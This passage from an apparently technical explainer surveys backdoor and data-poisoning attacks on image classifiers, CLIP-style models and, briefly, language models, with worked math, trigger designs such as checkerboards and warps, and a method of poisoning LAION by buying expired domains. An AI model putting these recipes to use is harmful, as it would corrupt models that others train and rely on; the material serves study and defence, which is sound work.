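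Objects can serve as triggers too. Adding 57 faces with digitally pasted purple sunglasses to the training data produced an attack success rate of about 90%, and a different pair of glasses never triggered the backdoor. Five volunteers then posed for photographs in real sunglasses. For two of them, 40 poisoned images were enough for every photograph to trigger the backdoor, but for the other three the success rate stayed below 100% even with 200.

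### How the model learns the trigger

The toy classifier shows why so few images can be enough. Suppose it has to separate class A from class B and has 10,000 training images, half of each class. The attacker puts a marker on 100 images of class A and labels them B. Give the classifier one extra input, $m$, which is 1 if the marker is present and 0 if it isn't, with a weight $w$ that starts at zero. The score for class B is then

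$$s = s_{\text{natural}} + w\,m$$

Suppose also that training has already fitted the natural content, so that images of class A score −5. The model is then more than 99% confident that they belong to class A. The 100 stamped images are labeled as another class, so each has a loss of about 5, compared with about 0.007 for a clean image of class A.

The gradient for $w$ contains the factor $m$, so clean images contribute nothing to it. Each stamped image contributes an upward change of $c = 1/(1+e^{s})$, which is 0.993 at a score of −5. Averaged over all 10,000 images, this raises the weight by about 0.01 per step at a step size of 1. No image has both the marker and the label A, so nothing lowers the weight. After about 600 steps it passes 5, and the model starts classifying stamped images as B. After another 840 steps it reaches 7, and the model assigns them the attacker's label with 88%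 confidence.

The score of every clean image stays the same throughout this process because $w$ is multiplied by zero. A test on clean images therefore gives the same result before and after the attack.

Real training adjusts the weights for natural content at the same time, and the stamped images push those weights toward B too. The 4,900 clean images of class A push them back toward A. Each clean image pushes very little at a score of −5, but it pushes harder if the score rises. If all images of class A share the same natural content, the two sides balance at a score of about −3.9, where the model is still 98% confident in A. As the marker's weight grows, the stamped images stop pushing and the score gradually falls back.

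The toy model also shows why attackers strengthen the trigger at test time. If training stops when $w$ is 4, a stamped image scores −1 and the attack fails. A marker twice as strong adds 8 instead of 4, so the image scores 3 and the attack succeeds. Likewise, with 115 poisoned images, the attack on the face recogniser succeeded 54% of the time when the test images used the training ratio and 97% when they used a higher one.

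If this classifier had been trained on clean data, $w$ would still be zero and the marker would have no effect. Gu and colleagues contrasted backdoors with adversarial examples, which they described as bugs in untampered models. They expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone fixed those bugs, because neural networks are meant to recognise particular patterns and treat them specially.

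### The need for spare capacity

The marker's weight could grow freely because ordinary images made no use of it. Manoj and Blum turned this observation into a general condition. They start from a family of possible classifiers, a distribution of ordinary images and a true rule $h^*$ that labels them. The *memorisation capacity* is the largest number $k$ of separate sets of inputs, $X_1, \dots, X_k$, that the family can label in any way at all without making mistakes on ordinary images. For every choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$, the family must contain a classifier $h$ with

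$$h(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr\big[h(x) = h^*(x)\big] = 1$$

where the probability is over ordinary images. The sets must therefore consist of inputs that ordinary data practically never contains.

Their main theorem concerns the sets that an attacker can reach by adding an allowed trigger to images outside the target class. If the capacity for such sets is at least one, a backdoor attack exists. If it is zero, none does. The number of poisoned images that suffices is of the order of

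$$\frac{V + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

$V$ is the VC dimension (a measure of how flexible the family is), $\delta$ is the chance that the attack fails, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered images that may escape it. The formula doesn't depend on the number of clean images. With a capacity of $k$, the attacker can plant $k$ backdoors with different triggers at once.

For linear classifiers, the capacity is at least $d - s$ if the images vary in only $s$ of the $d$ available directions. The dark corner pixels of an MNIST digit are examples of unused directions.

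A backdoor is impossible when the classifier has no spare capacity to change the labels of some images without mislabelling ordinary ones. Suppose each image has only two values, ordinary images fill an entire disc, and the classifier is a straight line through the centre. To change the label of any point, the attacker has to rotate the line, which also changes the labels of a whole wedge of the disc. That wedge contains ordinary images, so the capacity is zero. A trigger that keeps the image inside the disc therefore cannot create a backdoor without reducing clean accuracy. An attacker who accepted some errors could rotate the line slightly, but would gain control only over images close to it.

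A backdoor can be learned even when ordinary data covers every possible input, because a more flexible family of classifiers can still have unused capacity. In Manoj and Blum's example, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label switches $s$ times across that range. A family that allows $d$ switches can memorise at least $(d-s)/2$ extra points, rounded down, because two extra switches are enough to give one point a different label from its neighbours.

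The theorem applies to classifiers with two classes and assumes a learner that always finds the classifier with the fewest training errors. Nobody can guarantee this for a deep network. Deep networks have far more weights than their task requires, and photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Both facts suggest a large capacity, but they don't show how large it is.

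### When clean images strengthen a backdoor

The toy classifier relied on clean images of class A to hold the natural content in place. An experiment on MNIST shows what can happen without them. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), the attack began with a small, fully connected network that already classified about 97% of digits correctly. The researchers then continued its training for 1,500 steps of 64 images on a new dataset with two parts:

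- 500 digits from 0 to 4 with a white square of three by three pixels in the bottom right corner, all labelled 7.
- 2,000 digits of the classes 5, 6, 8 and 9 with their correct labels and no trigger. Half of them had a white square in the bottom left corner, so that the network couldn't treat every white square as a sign of a 7.

The researchers tested the trigger on 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, which they had never poisoned, and the network read only 9.8% of them as 7. After they added 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 to the same poison, half of them again with the harmless square, the network read 60.5% of the triggered 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Without the trigger, it read at most 0.3% as 7. These figures are averages over 20 runs.

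Adding the same number of correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the rate to 6.2%, so extra data alone doesn't explain the rise. More training on the poisoned digits doesn't explain it either. All runs had the same number of steps, so the network trained on each poisoned digit about 38 times without the clean digits and only about 8 times with them.

The results on digits from 0 to 4 suggest why. The network classified nearly all of these as 7 when they had the trigger, with or without the added clean digits. But without the clean digits, it also classified 83.5% of them as 7 when they had no trigger. It had mostly learned to label the digits 0 to 4 as 7, which fits the poisoned data as well as a rule about the square does. A digit has many more bright pixels than a nine-pixel square, so the network can learn the new label mostly from the digit itself. Clean digits from 0 to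 4 contradict that rule, so only the square can explain the poisoned labels, and a rule about the square also applies to a 5 or a 9.

Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model. It predicts the fraction $L$ of the poison's effect that carries over to inputs with the trigger but without the content of the poisoned examples:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{\kappa}{n_p} + \dfrac{\kappa}{a + n_c}}$$

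Here $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n_c$ is the number of clean examples of the same kind. The constants $\kappa$ and $a$ describe how strongly training discourages reliance on the trigger and on the ordinary content, respectively. The trigger is a small signal, so $\kappa$ is much larger than $a$. With the illustrative values $\kappa = 1{,}500$ and $a = 50$, 5,000 poisoned examples have 3% of their full effect on their own and 76% when the training data also includes 100,000 clean examples.

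They named the effect *homeopathic learning*, after the belief that dilution strengthens a remedy, and found it in language models as well. It probably has modest practical importance for image classifiers. A real training set nearly always contains clean images of the classes that the attacker poisons, so the undiluted case, where the backdoor is weak, would seldom arise. The effect matters more to someone who tests a suspicious batch by training on that batch alone, since the test could miss a backdoor that training on the full dataset would produce.

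### How poison gets into a dataset

Chen and colleagues considered an attacker inside a company's data team. Outsiders can also tamper with training data when it is gathered from the web. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of 408 million web addresses of pictures with their captions, and users must download the pictures from those addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that some of the domain names had expired. Anyone can buy an expired domain and put different pictures at the old addresses.

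In "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical", Carlini et al. estimated that $60 would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. For COYO-700M, a newer collection, $1,000 was enough to buy control of 0.1% on the day it was released. To find out whether people still downloaded such collections, they bought six domains from each of ten datasets and recorded the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

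The buyer of a domain cannot change the captions, but can choose domains whose pictures already have useful ones. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 pictures, 0.00025% of the total. The trained model mislabeled one chosen image in 60% of trials. This attack used no trigger and affected only that image, so it shows that poisoned pictures can enter the training data and affect the model, but not that a backdoor would work at the same rate.

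They looked for signs that anyone had already bought domains for this purpose, in LAION-400M and in a smaller collection, and found none. As a defence, they proposed publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. Downloaders could then reject any picture that no longer matched its hash. But this would also reject many pictures that had changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. About 175 million of LAION-400M's pictures had changed within five months of its release, and a strict check would have rejected all of them.

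People usually use these collections to train image-text models such as CLIP, which learn from captions instead of a fixed list of labels. Such a model turns each picture and each caption into a list of numbers, and training brings the lists for matching pictures and captions closer together. To classify a picture, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a basketball", and picks the one whose numbers are closest to the picture's.

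Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, planted a backdoor in contrastive image-text models by stamping a small checkerboard on various pictures and pairing them with captions about the target class. They varied the captions because a model given only one could fit the poisoned pairs by changing how it represents that caption, without changing how it represents the pictures. Using many captions makes it easier for the model to change how it represents the stamped pictures instead. Poisoning 300 of 3 million pictures, or 0.01%, made the backdoor work about half the time, with a checkerboard that covered less than 1% of the picture.

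Larger models were easier to poison. A model with 1 million weights never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million learned it in some runs, and one with 30 million learned it every time. Manoj and Blum's theory would suggest this, since larger models have more spare capacity, but the larger models also learned everything else better.

### The number of poisoned images or their share

Researchers usually report poisoning as a percentage of the dataset, but the toy classifier gives a reason to think that adding clean images doesn't dilute the poison. In practice, training takes a small batch of $b$ images at each step and passes through the whole dataset several times. On each pass, every stamped image pushes the marker's weight once, by about $\eta c/b$ for a step size of $\eta$. A hundred stamped images therefore give a hundred pushes per pass, however many clean images there are. Doubling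 the clean data halves the poison's share, but it also doubles the number of steps in a pass. The share matters only if the owner keeps the total number of steps fixed, because training then uses each stamped image less often.

Carlini and Terzis trained image-text models on datasets of different sizes, keeping the number of poisoned pictures fixed. With 300 poisoned pictures, the backdoor was equally strong in datasets from 50,000 to 3 million pictures, although the poisoned share differed sixtyfold. With 75, it stayed strong up to a million pictures and weakened at 2 and 3 million. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which poisons captions instead of pictures, kept the poisoned share fixed while increasing the dataset size. Success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned samples, then levelled off, so it did not depend on the share alone.

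The largest experiments are on language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The larger models were trained on proportionally more clean text, yet 250 poisoned documents were enough for every size, and 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In *SilentCall* (2026), a study of 161 training runs on a smaller language model, the model never learned a backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data. Most of the evidence therefore suggests that a backdoor requires a minimum number of poisoned examples rather than a minimum share of the data, but that number differs between attacks.

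The strength of each poisoned example is part of the reason. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that a single example can be enough if it is strong enough. For a linear classifier trained on $n$ images of length at most $R$, the poisoned example needs a length $r$ of more than

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + 4/C}\right)$$

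where $\tau$ limits how far any clean image overlaps with the trigger's direction, and $C$ is a training setting that controls how heavily errors count. If there is no overlap, as with the toy classifier's marker, $\tau$ is zero and the required length is $1/\sqrt{C}$, whatever the size of the dataset. With some overlap, the required length grows with $n$, because the clean images now push against the trigger. Peinemann and colleagues report complete success on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at lengths far below this worst case. They didn't study whether anyone would notice such an example, and an image file limits the length because no pixel value can exceed 255.

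The share of poisoned examples matters again when poison becomes very rare. Clarke and colleagues repeated their MNIST experiment with 50 poisoned digits and a fixed number of training steps. The success rate fell from 13.0% to 9.3% as they raised the number of clean digits from 5,000 to 9,000. With 9,000 clean digits, batches contained fewer than 0.5 poisoned digits on average.

There is less evidence for ordinary classifiers with a fixed list of labels. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports that they generally need a poisoning rate of 1% to 10%, at least a hundred times the rate that worked on CLIP. But the face recogniser learned its backdoor from 115 images among about 600,000, or 0.02%, so the higher figure probably reflects experimenters' habits more than the minimum needed. However, Chen and colleagues drew 90 images per person on each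 pass to give everyone equal weight, and an average person had fewer than 500 images. The 115 poisoned faces therefore made up roughly a fifth of what the model saw under the target person's name. Adding clean photographs of other people would not have lowered that share.

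## Faint triggers and poisoned images with correct labels

Most of the backdoors described so far can be noticed by inspecting the training set, because the trigger is visible or the poisoned images have labels that plainly don't fit. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that the wrong labels are easy to find. They trained an ordinary classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to compute the loss on 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, compared with fewer than one on average in a random selection of the same size, and a person looking through those 300 could see that some of the labels were wrong.

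An attacker can make the trigger less obvious by spreading it thinly over every pixel, and can avoid wrong labels by poisoning only images that already belong to the target class. Both choices make the backdoor harder to plant.

### Triggers that cover the whole image

The simplest whole-image trigger is a fixed pattern added to each picture. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, used a sine wave, and later papers call their attack SIG. In an image with $m$ columns, the change to every pixel in column $j$ is

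$$v(j) = \Delta \sin(2\pi j f/m)$$

For road signs 32 pixels wide, the strength $\Delta$ is 20 steps out of 255 and the frequency $f$ is 6, which gives six soft vertical bands. The network can learn this pattern much as it would learn a sticker, because the pattern changes the same pixels by the same amounts each time.

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) shifts the image's content slightly instead of adding anything to it. The method assigns a small random displacement to each point in a four by four grid over the image, then interpolates between the points to get smoothly varying displacements, typically a fraction of a pixel, for all the pixels. Every triggered image uses the same displacements. In the experiments, the attacker gives the poisoned images wrong labels and runs the training.

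At first, the network seemed to learn stray pixel-level traces of the warping rather than the warp itself. When Nguyen and Tran searched for the smallest change that would make it classify images as "airplane", they found a few scattered dots. They then added decoys to the training data, so that 10% of the images had the chosen warp and the target label, and 20% had a randomly altered warp and the correct label. Only the shape of the chosen warp now predicted the target label. On CIFAR-10, the trigger succeeded 99.55% of the time, and the network classified 93.55% of randomly warped images correctly.

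The warp also worked as a trigger when the images were photographed. Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 triggered images on a screen and photographed them with a phone, and the attack worked on 96% of the photographs.

They also tested whether people could spot the triggers by explaining each attack to 40 people, then showing them 25 original road signs and 25 with triggers. People mistook only 2.7% of the signs with SIG's bands for originals, but 38.6% of the warped signs, which is not far from the 50% expected from guessing. Barni and colleagues had called the bands almost invisible, which may be true for someone who doesn't know what to look for.

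A trigger can also differ from image to image. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020), the attacker trains one network to hide a short piece of text in a picture with as little visible change as possible, and a second network to read it back. The noise that encodes the text depends on the picture, even though the text is always the same. With 10% of the training images poisoned and wrongly labelled, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time on 200 ImageNet classes.

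To find out what the victim network had learned, Li and colleagues added the noise made for one test image to another. The success rate fell to 23.3% on ImageNet, so the network was mostly detecting noise that matched its image. On a set of faces, however, the swapped noise still worked 98.1% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest this is because faces resemble one another. If so, the encoder probably produced much the same noise for each face, so those triggers were barely sample-specific.

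The same experiments show that a trigger can be hard to see even when it changes some values a lot. The largest change in an ImageNet picture averaged about 83 steps, ten times the usual limit for adversarial perturbations. A faintly blended square changed values by only about 23 steps, but Li and colleagues found it quite obvious, especially on dark backgrounds.

A trigger can be too faint for the network to learn. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) also hides text in images, and reports that shorter text is harder for people to notice but also harder for the network to learn. Nguyen and Tran found that very weak warps were also hard to learn, because the network treated the poisoned images as ordinary pictures with wrong labels.

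### Why correct labels make poisoning harder

A wrong label helps the attacker because the network can't predict it from the picture's content, so it has to learn to use something else, such as the trigger. If the label is correct, the network can predict it from the content alone.

The toy classifier with an extra marker input shows how much difference this makes. When the attacker marked 100 images of class A and labelled them B, each pushed the marker's weight up with a strength of 0.993, and the weight passed 5 after about 600 steps. Suppose the attacker instead marks 100 images of class B and leaves their labels alone. Their content already gives a score of +5, so each image pushes with a strength of only

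$$c = \frac{1}{1+e^{5}} \approx 0.007$$

This is about 150 times weaker, and it weakens further as the marker's weight grows, because the marker raises a score that is already right. The weight would need about 2.2 million steps to pass 5, where the marker outweighs the content of a class A image.

A real network learns the content and the trigger together, so the trigger can gain some weight before the network has learned to predict the labels fully from the content. Turner and colleagues tested this by stamping a small black-and-white patch only on images of the target class. Even at 25% poisoning, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one target class.

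Barni and colleagues did better by poisoning a large part of the target class. For MNIST they used a brightness ramp that rises by 30 steps from the left edge of the image to the right. The table gives the attack success rate for two target digits when the test images had the same ramp.

| Share of the target class poisoned | Target digit 4 | Target digit 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 67% |
| 30% | 67% | 73% |
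| 40% | 69% | 91% |

The attack's success fell rapidly when less than 20% of the class was poisoned. If too much of the class were poisoned, the network could come to rely on the ramp and fail to recognise digits without it. Barni and colleagues want the trigger to be sufficient for the target label but not necessary.

Their road-sign results were less convincing. With SIG's bands on 20% of the target class's images, success ranged from 26% to 73% across four target signs at the weakest test strength, and from 78% to 93% at the strongest. These figures average only the seven of 15 classes on which the attack succeeded most often, so the rate over all classes must be lower.

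### Making the network need the trigger

Turner and colleagues made the images' content harder to learn from. They took correctly labelled images of the target class and used projected gradient descent to add adversarial noise that raised the loss of a separate model, which had been trained on adversarial examples to resist such noise. They then stamped the trigger on top and kept the original label. A person still sees a bird labelled "bird", but the noise makes the bird hard for the network to recognise, so the trigger becomes the easier way to fit the label.

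In the toy classifier, noise that lowers the content's score from +5 to 0 cuts the time the marker needs from 2.2 million steps to about 15,000. Noise that lowers the score to −5 cuts it to about 600 steps, the same as with wrong labels. The calculation assumes that the noise keeps working throughout training, although the attacker computed the noise on a different model.

The adversarial noise appears only in the training images. At test time, the attacker adds only the trigger to a picture. The attack uses one model's vulnerability to adversarial noise, which persists even after adversarial training, to plant a backdoor in another model.

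Turner and colleagues also weakened image content by using a generative model to blend an image of the target class partly towards another class. To make the trigger less visible, they shifted the pixels under the patch by a limited amount instead of replacing them. They also copied the patch into all four corners so that the random cropping and flipping common in training wouldn't remove it.

Two later attacks leave the images' content unchanged and use a surrogate model to compute a more effective poison. Narcissus (Zeng et al., 2023) optimises the trigger by searching for one faint pattern that, when added to many different images, makes the surrogate more confident in the target class. A network trained on poisoned images can then learn to use the pattern as strong extra evidence for a label that is already correct.

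Sleeper Agent, which Souri, Fowl and colleagues published in 2022, poisons images by matching weight gradients. The attacker calculates how the surrogate's weights would move if it trained on triggered images with the target label, then makes small changes to correctly labelled training images until training on them would move the weights in nearly the same direction. The changed images don't need to contain the trigger. The toy classifier can't reproduce this, because training on an image without the marker never changes the marker's weight. In a deep network, the same weights respond to many patterns, so training on one image can change the response to another.

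In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared these attacks on CIFAR-10. They first used 20 poisoned images with changes of at most 10/255, then 500 with each attack's published settings.

| Attack | 20 images, budget 10/255 | 500 images, published settings |
|---|---|---|
| SIG | 0.36% | 92.5% |
| Turner and colleagues | 0.57% | 23.12% |
| Narcissus | 0.53% | 50.1% |
| Sleeper Agent | 0.70% | 61.3% |

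The Sleeper Agent figures cover a single source class, because that attack turns one chosen class into another. The figures also come from researchers presenting a rival attack, and other re-runs can give very different results. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) also used 500 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images and reports at least 96% success for Turner's attack. Lukas and Kerschbaum describe the trigger itself as adversarial, so they may have tested a stronger version of the attack. In the same experiments, WaNet's warp succeeded only 29% of the time with correct labels, although it works almost perfectly with wrong ones.

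### Why a faint pattern can be easy to learn

All four attacks failed with 20 images, but Yang and colleagues reached 95.72% with the same number and budget. Their trigger is a checkerboard of single pixels, each slightly brighter or darker than its neighbours. They chose it by looking for the faint pattern that stands out most from ordinary variation between photographs.

For example, suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 across natural images, and their correlation is 0.95 because neighbouring pixels usually look alike. Their sum then has a variance of $1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.95 = 3.9$, while their difference has a variance of only $1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.95 = 0.1$.

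A trigger that adds 1 to both pixels raises the sum by 2. One that adds 1 to the first pixel and subtracts 1 from the second raises the difference by 2. To see how much each shift stands out, square it and divide by the natural variance:

$$\frac{2^2}{3.9} \approx 1.03 \qquad\qquad \frac{2^2}{0.1} = 40$$

Both triggers change each pixel by the same amount, but the alternating one is 39 times more separable from natural variation, because many photographs are a little brighter than average and very few have neighbouring pixels that alternate between light and dark.

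For a whole image, let $\delta$ be the pattern, $\alpha$ its strength and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how pixel values vary together in natural images. Adding the pattern to every image shifts the whole distribution without changing its spread. The separability, measured along the direction that shows it best, is

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

An attacker who can't see the training data doesn't know $\Sigma$, so Yang and colleagues assume only that each pixel tends to resemble the four pixels next to it, and that the pattern is the same in all three colours. Maximising separability then mostly means making the squared differences between neighbours as large as possible. A checkerboard maximises the difference for every pair, and under these assumptions only the checkerboard and its reverse are optimal. The attacker needs no data or surrogate model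 to construct it.

This may also explain some of Barni and colleagues' results. Their ramp worked on MNIST, where the background is almost uniformly dark, so a slight slope in brightness is unusual. They found that a network could hardly detect the same ramp in road-sign photographs, whose brightness varies much more.

Separability isn't the whole explanation, though. Yang and colleagues compared several patterns with 20 poisoned images and a budget of 10/255:

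| Pattern | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random black and white specks | 4.15% |
| Horizontal one-pixel stripes | 58.44% |
| Vertical one-pixel stripes | 84.01% |
| Checkerboard of two-by-two blocks | 33.93% |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 95.72% |

Under Yang and colleagues' assumptions, specks and one-pixel stripes are about equally separable, because about half of all neighbouring pairs differ in each, yet the stripes worked far better. The network probably learns a regular pattern more easily because it applies the same small filters across the whole image, and a regular pattern produces the same response everywhere. They also calculated a pattern from the real covariance of CIFAR-10. It succeeded only 10.23% of the time when the three colours were allowed to differ, but 93.48% of the time when they had to match. A pattern must therefore be distinctive in a way that the network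 can easily detect.

The 20 poisoned images were 0.04% of CIFAR-10's training set and 0.4% of the target class. Even a single poisoned image gave the attack a success rate of 74.41%. Networks trained on clean data assigned at most about 5% of checkered images to the target class, so the poisoned networks had learned their response to the checkerboard from the poisoned images. With 20 poisoned images, the attack succeeded only 35.77% of the time against a vision transformer, which doesn't rely on small repeated filters in the same way.

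The attack was also weaker on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with much larger pictures. It needed a budget of 16/255 and 520 poisoned images to succeed 83.76% of the time, and the rate fell to 59.23% with 460 images. The 520 images were 0.4% of the dataset but 40% of the target class. Controlling that much of a class is much less plausible for an attacker than adding 20 images.

### Compression and the number of poisoned images

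A checkerboard is easy to learn because it changes sharply from one pixel to the next, while natural images vary little at that scale. JPEG compression discards this fine detail, so it also destroys the checkerboard easily. On CIFAR-10, compression at quality settings from 50 to 85 reduced the checkerboard's success rate to below 1%. At quality 95, which keeps more detail, the success rate was 44.77%.

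A coarser pattern survives compression better but is harder to learn. Yang and colleagues switched to blocks of two by two pixels and raised the number of poisoned images from 20 to 100. At quality 75, a common default, this trigger succeeded 23.87% of the time. When they doubled its strength in the test images, it succeeded 94.64% of the time.

Compression can weaken an attack before training begins, because people usually store and share image collections in compressed form. Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, compressed both the clean and the poisoned images and then trained networks on them. On CIFAR-10, FTrojan, a trigger that faintly changes an image's frequencies, succeeded only 12.53% of the time. WaNet, which warps the image smoothly, still succeeded 77.58% of the time, probably because a warp moves whole edges and depends less on fine detail.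 But with a different network design, WaNet succeeded only 16.74% of the time, so warping doesn't reliably survive compression.

Attacks that use correctly labeled poisoned images also did badly. On compressed road signs, Sleeper Agent succeeded 10.04% of the time and Narcissus 17.27%. Something other than compression may explain part of these low rates, since both attacks also performed poorly in several of Yang's uncompressed tests.

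Lukas and Kerschbaum studied a different trade-off, in which poisoning more images makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier for the owner to detect in the finished model. They scored detectability from 0.5, where a detector does no better than guessing, to 1, where it always distinguishes poisoned models from clean ones. With a small visible patch and wrong labels on CIFAR-10, 5 poisoned images gave a success rate of 69% and a detectability of 0.56. With 20 images, these rose to 99% and 0.80. Removing the backdoor lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point after 10 poisoned images, and by nearly two after 2,000.

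Correct labels can make this trade-off worse for the attacker. The same patch needed 750 correctly labelled images to reach a success rate of 60%, with a detectability of 0.81. Poisoned images with correct labels are harder to spot by looking through the training images, but they may leave clearer signs in the model.

Lukas and Kerschbaum varied the number of poisoned images but not the faintness of the trigger, so their trade-off applies to faint triggers only to the extent that these need more poisoned images. Using more images also doesn't make every attack with correct labels easier to detect. Their version of Turner's attack had a detectability of 0.68 with 500 images, compared with 0.76 for a visible patch on 50 wrongly labelled images.

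## What a network learns from noise in its training images

A backdoor has no effect until someone adds its trigger to a test image. Noise in the training images can also change how a network classifies ordinary test images, but only if the noise contains information about the labels.

Suppose someone adds noise to all 5,000 training images of one CIFAR-10 class, flipping a coin to decide whether each pixel value goes up or down by 8/255. If they flip new coins for every image, the changes mostly cancel. The average shift of a pixel value across the class is then typically

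$$\frac{8/255}{\sqrt{5000}} \approx 0.0004$$

or about a ninth of one brightness step. If they use the same pattern in every image, nothing cancels, and the average shift stays at 8/255, or about 0.031. In the toy classifier, the weight gradient is a scaled copy of the image, so the repeated pattern moves the weights about 70 times as far. It also appears in every image of the class and in no others, which makes it a shortcut to the label.

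Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) found in *Unlearnable Examples* that random noise did little harm on CIFAR-10 if it differed from image to image. When all images of a class shared the same random noise, the network eventually stopped learning useful content, although ending training after about 15 passes through the data avoided this. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) measured a clean accuracy of 90.5% with noise that differed between images, compared with 94.6% without noise, in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*.

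Calculated noise can differ in every image and still carry a common cue, because it all comes from the weights of one network.

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is *useful* if it tends to agree with the label:

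$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \geq \rho > 0$$

It is *robustly useful* if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second.

A small example shows why training can favour such features. Suppose a coarse feature averages +1 for ships and −1 for trucks, with a standard deviation of 1, and a fine feature averages +0.05 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.025. If both are normally distributed, the coarse feature alone identifies the class correctly 84% of the time, and the fine one 98%. If they also vary independently, the best linear rule weights each feature by its average divided by its variance, or 1 and 80. A typical ship then scores $1 + 80 \times 0.05 = 5$. An attacker who lowers the fine feature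 by 0.1 reduces the score to −3, so the rule classifies the ship as a truck, while the same change to the coarse feature reduces the score only to 4.9. Ilyas and colleagues analyse such data and trace the vulnerability to a mismatch between the attacker's measure of distance and the natural spread of the data.

To find out whether photographs contain useful non-robust features, they ran the following experiment:

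1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends every image of one class to the same other class.
3. Add a small adversarial perturbation that makes the network classify the image as the target class.
4. Change the image's label to the target class.
5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

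Nearly the whole training set looks mislabelled to a person, who might see a dog in an image labelled "cat". The table gives the new network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed and relabelled at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed and relabelled by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

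Under random relabelling, the visible content is unrelated to the label, so a network that used only that content would get about 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is a harder test, because a network that learned from the visible content would classify real dogs as cats and score close to zero. The 43.7% must therefore come from the perturbations. The new network could recognise real cats only because the perturbations that had pushed dogs towards "cat" contained patterns also found in real photographs of cats.

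In roughly the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that kept only the features used by a network trained to resist perturbations. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with good robust accuracy. In another test, they trained five network designs on images relabelled by the fixed rule. The designs that learned most from these images were also the most easily fooled by adversarial examples transferred from the original network. This suggests that transfer works because different networks learn similar non-robust features.

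### Objections to the experiment

The perturbations might also contain faint traces of robust features. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that such traces could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy that a network gained from randomly relabelled images, which weakens that result. The traces are less likely to explain the result for the fixed relabelling rule, where the strong robust features in each image point to the wrong answer.

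Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer between networks. A new network trained on these examples can't learn to classify clean images. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit quirks of a single network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but reply that useful non-robust features will keep networks vulnerable unless training discourages them.

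How much a new network learns from the noise also depends on the network used to compute it. In *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020) repeated the relabelling experiment with source networks trained in four ways. They measured how gradually each source network's confidence shifted from one class to another along the path to an adversarial example. New networks learned less from the noise when this shift was more gradual. The source networks' own accuracy didn't explain the difference.

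Simple mathematical models of the experiment can mislead. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that a classifier for two normally distributed classes can reach perfect clean accuracy after training on adversarial data that is almost entirely mislabelled. This result doesn't carry over to CIFAR-10. The relabelling experiment is therefore better evidence about photographs than the ships and trucks example, which only shows how a useful feature can be fragile.

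### The same noise with the original labels

If a perturbed image of a dog keeps the label "dog", the noise hinders learning. Fowl and colleagues used 250 steps of projected gradient descent to add adversarial noise to every CIFAR-10 training image without changing the labels. Networks trained on these images had a clean accuracy of 40.1% with a noise budget of 4/255 and 6.25% with a budget of 8/255, where random guessing would give 10%. The networks couldn't even classify the original versions of their training images.

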